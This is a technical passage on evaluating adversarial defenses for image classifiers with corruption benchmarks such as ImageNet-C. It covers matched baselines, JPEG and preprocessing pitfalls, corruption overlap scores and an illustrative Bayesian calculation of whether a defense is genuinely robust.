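Two undefended networks can have quite different corruption scores even if they do about equally well on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured a clean error of 31.0% for VGG-11 and 30.2% for ResNet-18, but their mCE (mean error on corrupted images, relative to AlexNet's) was 93.5 and 84.7. DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images, 25.6% against 23.9%, but has a better mCE, 73.4 against 76.7. A tester who compared a defended DenseNet with an undefended ResNet could credit the defense with a gain that came from the network's design.

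Models being compared should share training settings as well as a design. *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness*, from the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, reproduces the ImageNet-C project notes, which rank methods based on ResNet-50. A data augmentation method called Patch Uniform has an mCE of 74.3 in that ranking, 2.4 points better than the standard ResNet-50. But the ResNet-50 that its developers trained for comparison scored 80.6, so the method itself lowered mCE by 6.3 points.

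If the defense involves fine-tuning an existing network, the undefended copy needs the same amount of fine-tuning. Hendrycks and Dietterich fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for five passes through images whose local contrast they had evened out. Its mCE fell from 76.7 to 74.5, but they compared it with the original network, so extra training may account for part of the improvement. Extra training may also partly explain why FARE and Sim-CLIP, the fine-tuned versions of CLIP, became less stable in noise.

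### Adjusting for clean accuracy

Many defenses lower clean accuracy, which also lowers every corruption score. The ImageNet tables in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) show how much this can matter.

| Network | Clean | ImageNet-C | Share of clean accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 39.5% | 51.5% |
| Adversarially trained WideResNet-50-2 | 68.6% | 36.1% | 52.6% |
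| ResNet-50 trained only on stylized pictures | 60.1% | 39.9% | 66.4% |

The adversarially trained network has 38% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255, while the ordinary network has 0%. On corrupted images, its accuracy is 3.4 points lower than the ordinary network's, but it keeps a slightly larger share of its clean accuracy. Which network copes better with corruption therefore depends on the measure. The networks also differ in width, so this isn't the clean comparison required in step 1.

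Relative measures can also mislead, as in the last row. The network trained on stylized pictures seems far more robust than the ordinary one when judged by the share of its accuracy it keeps, but it gets almost the same number of corrupted images right. Its share is high mainly because it does badly on clean images. A network that guesses at random would lose no accuracy to corruption. A tester needs both measures, and a gain is most convincing when it appears in both.

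It is safer to train the undefended copy fully and report the difference in clean accuracy than to match clean accuracy by stopping the copy's training early. Yang and colleagues found that networks represent corrupted images more consistently early in training, so stopping early could change how consistently the copy represents them, which the tester wants to hold fixed.

### What the noise-trained copy adds

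Noise augmentation greatly improves accuracy on noisy images with little loss of accuracy on clean ones, so it shows how much of a defense's gain might come from noise in its training. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.4$ and measured 65.2% accuracy in such noise. It still classified 74.2% of clean images correctly, against 75.9% for a network trained only on clean images. If a defense also trains on noise and does no better than a network trained with noise augmentation alone, its other parts may have contributed nothing.

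A defense that wasn't trained on noise doesn't need to match the noise-trained copy to be genuine. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, whose adversarial robustness was real, did far better on shot noise than the ordinary network but worse than a noise-trained one.

The extra copy also helps check the test itself. If even a network trained on noise hardly beats the ordinary one on noisy images, the tester should suspect the files or the preprocessing before drawing conclusions about the defense. The test images must also be new to the network, because accuracy on training images can be far higher. In noise with $\sigma=0.15$, a CIFAR-10 network trained on that noise classified 99.9% of its training images correctly but only 77.5% of the test images.

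### JPEG files that hide a gain

A noise test run on the released ImageNet-C files can miss most of the gain it is meant to measure. The files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so the images with Gaussian noise also have some compression damage. Ford and colleagues tested the same noise-trained network on these files and on images corrupted in memory, with no compression afterwards. At the highest severity of Gaussian noise, its accuracy was 57% in memory and 10% on the files, although a person can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

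They also ran an ordinary network on both versions. The table gives accuracies in percent, and the Gaussian noise row averages all five severities.

| Corruption | Ordinary, in memory | Noise-trained, in memory | Difference | Ordinary, JPEG files | Noise-trained, JPEG files | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3 | 67.5 | +27.2 | 36.6 | 40.3 | +3.7 |
| Contrast, mildest | 68.2 | 66.5 | −1.7 | 62.5 | 63.9 | +1.4 |
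| Fog, mildest | 67.3 | 65.1 | −2.1 | 61.3 | 62.9 | +1.6 |
| Fog, severest | 51.0 | 39.6 | −11.4 | 42.9 | 40.3 | −2.5 |

A 27-point gain on noise shrinks to less than 4 points on the files. For mild fog and contrast changes, a small loss on images in memory becomes a small gain on the files. This reversal appears at the three mildest severities of both corruptions but not at the two severest, so an average over all five would hide it.

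The collapse on noise probably happens because JPEG compression discards some of the fine detail that makes up random noise. The remaining noise is no longer independent from pixel to pixel, so it differs from the noise in training. I suspect an adversarially trained network would lose less, since it never learned the exact statistics of one kind of noise, but Ford and colleagues had no robust ImageNet network to test.

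The benchmark's makers strongly prefer the JPEG files, according to the project notes, because everyone then tests on the same pictures. That is a good reason to use them when comparing scores between papers. For a corruption test, noise added in memory is better, since the half-space argument concerns pure Gaussian noise and JPEG compression alters it. A tester can make the noise repeatable by fixing the random seed and publishing the code. CIFAR-10-C doesn't have the compression problem because its makers stored the images uncompressed.

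### Preprocessing and adaptation

In May 2022, Croce and colleagues announced that they had been preparing ImageNet-C pictures wrongly for their public ranking. Their code enlarged each picture to 256 by 256 pixels and then cut out the central 224 by 224. This is common for ImageNet photographs, but the ImageNet-C pictures were already 224 by 224. The crop removed about 23% of each picture's area, and enlarging also blends neighbouring pixels, which softens noise. When they dropped the extra step, the top two entries in the ranking swapped places.

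Neither network had been altered. If such a step can change which of two networks ranks first, it could also change whether a defense narrowly beats its undefended copy. Even with the right steps, very small differences mean little. The same ordinary ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of 76.52% in one of Croce and colleagues' tables and 76.72% in another, and they warn that software versions cause small fluctuations. Results also vary between training runs, so training each copy several times is worthwhile.

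A tester must also decide whether a network may adapt to the corruption. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, argue that benchmarks such as ImageNet-C underestimate robustness in many applications because they don't let the network adapt. A camera in fog, for example, takes many foggy pictures, which a network can use to update its normalization statistics. Allowing this may be a fair way to judge a camera system. But a corruption test should either let both the defended network and the undefended copy adapt to a batch of pictures or have both classify one picture at a time.

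### When several corruptions measure one ability

An average over 15 corruptions can count the same ability several times. ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur, but only one corruption that changes brightness. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) measured such overlap by testing whether training on one corruption helps with another.

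They define a network's robustness to corruption $c$ as $R_c=A_c/A_{\text{clean}}$, its accuracy on corrupted images divided by its clean accuracy. They then train three copies of a network, one on clean images (std), one with corruption 1 added to half of the images (m1) and one with corruption 2 (m2). The overlap score is

$$O_{1,2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R_2^{m1}-R_2^{\text{std}}}{R_2^{m2}-R_2^{\text{std}}}+\frac{R_1^{m2}-R_1^{\text{std}}}{R_1^{m1}-R_1^{\text{std}}}\right)\right\}$$

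Each fraction is the gain from training on the other corruption divided by the gain from training on the tested one. Suppose the ordinary copy keeps 50% of its clean accuracy under either corruption, and a copy trained on either one keeps 90% under that same corruption. If the copy trained on the first keeps 80% under the second, and the copy trained on the second keeps 70% under the first, their overlap is $\tfrac12(30/40+20/40)\approx0.63$. A corruption has an overlap of 1 with itself.

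Laugros and colleagues computed this for every pair in ImageNet-C, using 100 ImageNet categories and two network designs, and got similar results for both designs. The noises overlap strongly with one another, and the corruptions that damage texture (noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression) overlap significantly. To see how overlap affects scores, they split the benchmark into the eight corruptions that overlap most (the noises, the blurs and pixelation) and the other seven. They also made two corruptions that don't overlap with any of the 15. "Border" paints over the edges of a picture, and "obstruction" covers a square inside it.

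The table gives corruption errors for versions of ResNet-50, where lower is better.

| Training | Eight overlapping | Other seven | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Ordinary and stylized pictures | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| Learned noise with local patterns | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment (another augmentation method) | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

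Training on learned noise lowered the error by 21 points on the overlapping group and 5 on the rest, so more than four fifths of its improvement on the benchmark came from the overlapping group. It did worse than the ordinary network on border and obstruction, as did two of the other three methods. So a good ImageNet-C average doesn't imply that a network can handle other kinds of damage.

The choice of weights also matters for adversarial training. In Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10-C results, the adversarially trained network's average gain of 4.6 points falls to 0.3 if the three noises count as one corruption and the five blurs as another. Neither set of weights is the correct one. It is better to look at pixel noise separately, since theory predicts a gain there, and not to base the conclusion on the average.

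Overlap also affects which corruptions count as unseen. Training a network on Gaussian noise also prepares it for shot noise, even if its training set contains no pictures with shot noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich provide four extra corruptions for tuning, but tuning on two of them, speckle noise and Gaussian blur, could raise scores on the main benchmark. Croce and colleagues added another benchmark, ImageNet-3DCC, partly because networks may have overfitted to ImageNet-C. It has 12 corruptions and uses scene geometry to make them more realistic, for example with fog that depends on distance.

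The border and obstruction corruptions are new to a network that has trained only on ImageNet-C's corruptions, but they are of little use for detecting gradient masking. The half-space model gives no reason to expect a genuinely robust network to do better when part of the picture is missing, so a tester could learn nothing about the defense from a poor result.

### Networks trained on the web

The rule against training on the benchmark's corruptions is hard to enforce for networks trained on pictures from the web. Web photographs are often JPEGs, and many are blurred, dim or foggy. Nobody can easily check how many of CLIP's training pictures resembled the corrupted images in ImageNet-C. A network may therefore score well because it has seen similar damage before, in which case the score doesn't show how well it would handle new kinds of damage.

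The undefended copy solves part of this problem, since both networks start with the same training. But if the original network already handles blur and JPEG damage well, a defense has little room to improve on it, and fine-tuning on ImageNet could make a sound defense look worse than no defense. Conversely, if a defense adds a component such as a purifier trained on web pictures, corrupted images in the purifier's training data could raise the score without making the network harder to attack.

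*LAION-C* (2025) is a benchmark for networks trained at web scale, with test images meant to be unlike those in training. It is a natural replacement for ImageNet-C for measuring how well such networks handle unfamiliar images. Before using it as a corruption test, someone would first have to show that genuinely robust networks do better on it than ordinary ones. Until then, freshly generated pixel noise is easier to interpret, and strong noise of this kind is probably less common on the web than blur or JPEG damage.

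### An illustrative calculation

How far a result should change one's mind depends on how often genuine and masked defenses each produce it. The percentages below are illustrative assumptions. Suppose that 30% of new defenses are genuine, that 90% of genuine defenses improve accuracy on images with pixel noise, and that 30% of masked ones do so for some other reason. (Two of the nine defenses from the 2018 conference showed no gradient masking.)

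Out of 100 such defenses, 30 are genuine and 27 of these show a gain. Of the 70 masked defenses, 21 show one. A defense with a gain is therefore one of 48, of which 27 are genuine:

$$P(\text{genuine}\mid\text{gain})=\frac{0.3\times0.9}{0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.3}=\frac{27}{48}\approx 56\%$$

The other 52 defenses show no gain, and only 3 of them, or about 6%, are genuine. A gain raises the probability that a defense is genuine from 30% to only 56%, so the tester still needs to run an adaptive attack. With no gain, the probability falls to 6%, and the developers would be wise to look for the fault before publishing.

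The next table repeats the calculation for two other situations, again with a 30% starting point and assumed rates.

| Situation | Gain if genuine | Gain if masked | Probability after a gain | Probability after no gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise, no noise in training | 90% | 30% | 56% | 6% |
| Pixel noise, defense trained on noise | 95% | 90% | 31% | 18% |
| ImageNet-C average, large budget | 50% | 30% | 42% | 23% |

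For a defense trained on noise, a gain changes the probability by about one percentage point. The absence of a gain would be more informative, but under these assumptions it happens less than one time in ten. Defenses that inject noise also belong in this row if they train with it. The last row reflects uncertainty about whether real robustness raises a benchmark average, and neither result there is strong evidence.

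Published data give only a rough indication of the true rates. Three CIFAR-10 networks appear in both of Croce and colleagues' rankings, one for attacks at 8/255 and one for corruptions. Their accuracy under AutoAttack is between 58% and 67%, and they average 76.8%, 80.1% and 82.8% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 73.5% for the ordinary network. On ImageNet, the one adversarially trained network in the corruption ranking scores below the ordinary one. These networks differ in size and training data, and their developers chose to submit them, so the rates can't be estimated by counting them.

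The assumed rate at which masked defenses show a gain matters most when the tested defense shows one. Ford and colleagues found no gain in any of six broken defenses, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 39%. A gain would raise the probability that the defense is genuinely robust to only 50% if the rate is 39%, but to 79% if it is 10%. The update also depends on the starting probability. Under the original rates, a gain should move a reader who starts at 10% to 25%, and one who starts at 70% to 88%.

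The calculation also treats every defense as either genuine or masked, but some are partly both. For example, parametric noise injection inflated the score of a network that adversarial training had already made partly robust. Such a defense could really improve accuracy on noisy images even though its claimed robust accuracy is far too high. It helps to define "genuine" in advance, for example as robust accuracy that would stay within a few points of the claim under a strong adaptive attack.

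Counting overlapping corruptions separately can make the evidence look much stronger than it is. Suppose the odds that a defense's robustness is genuine start at 3 to 7, and a gain on one type of noise triples them. If the defense improves on Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, and the tester counts these as three independent results, the probability rises to 92%. But a network that handles one of these noises well nearly always handles the other two well, so the three gains are only slightly stronger evidence than one, and the probability should stay close to the 56% that a single gain would give.
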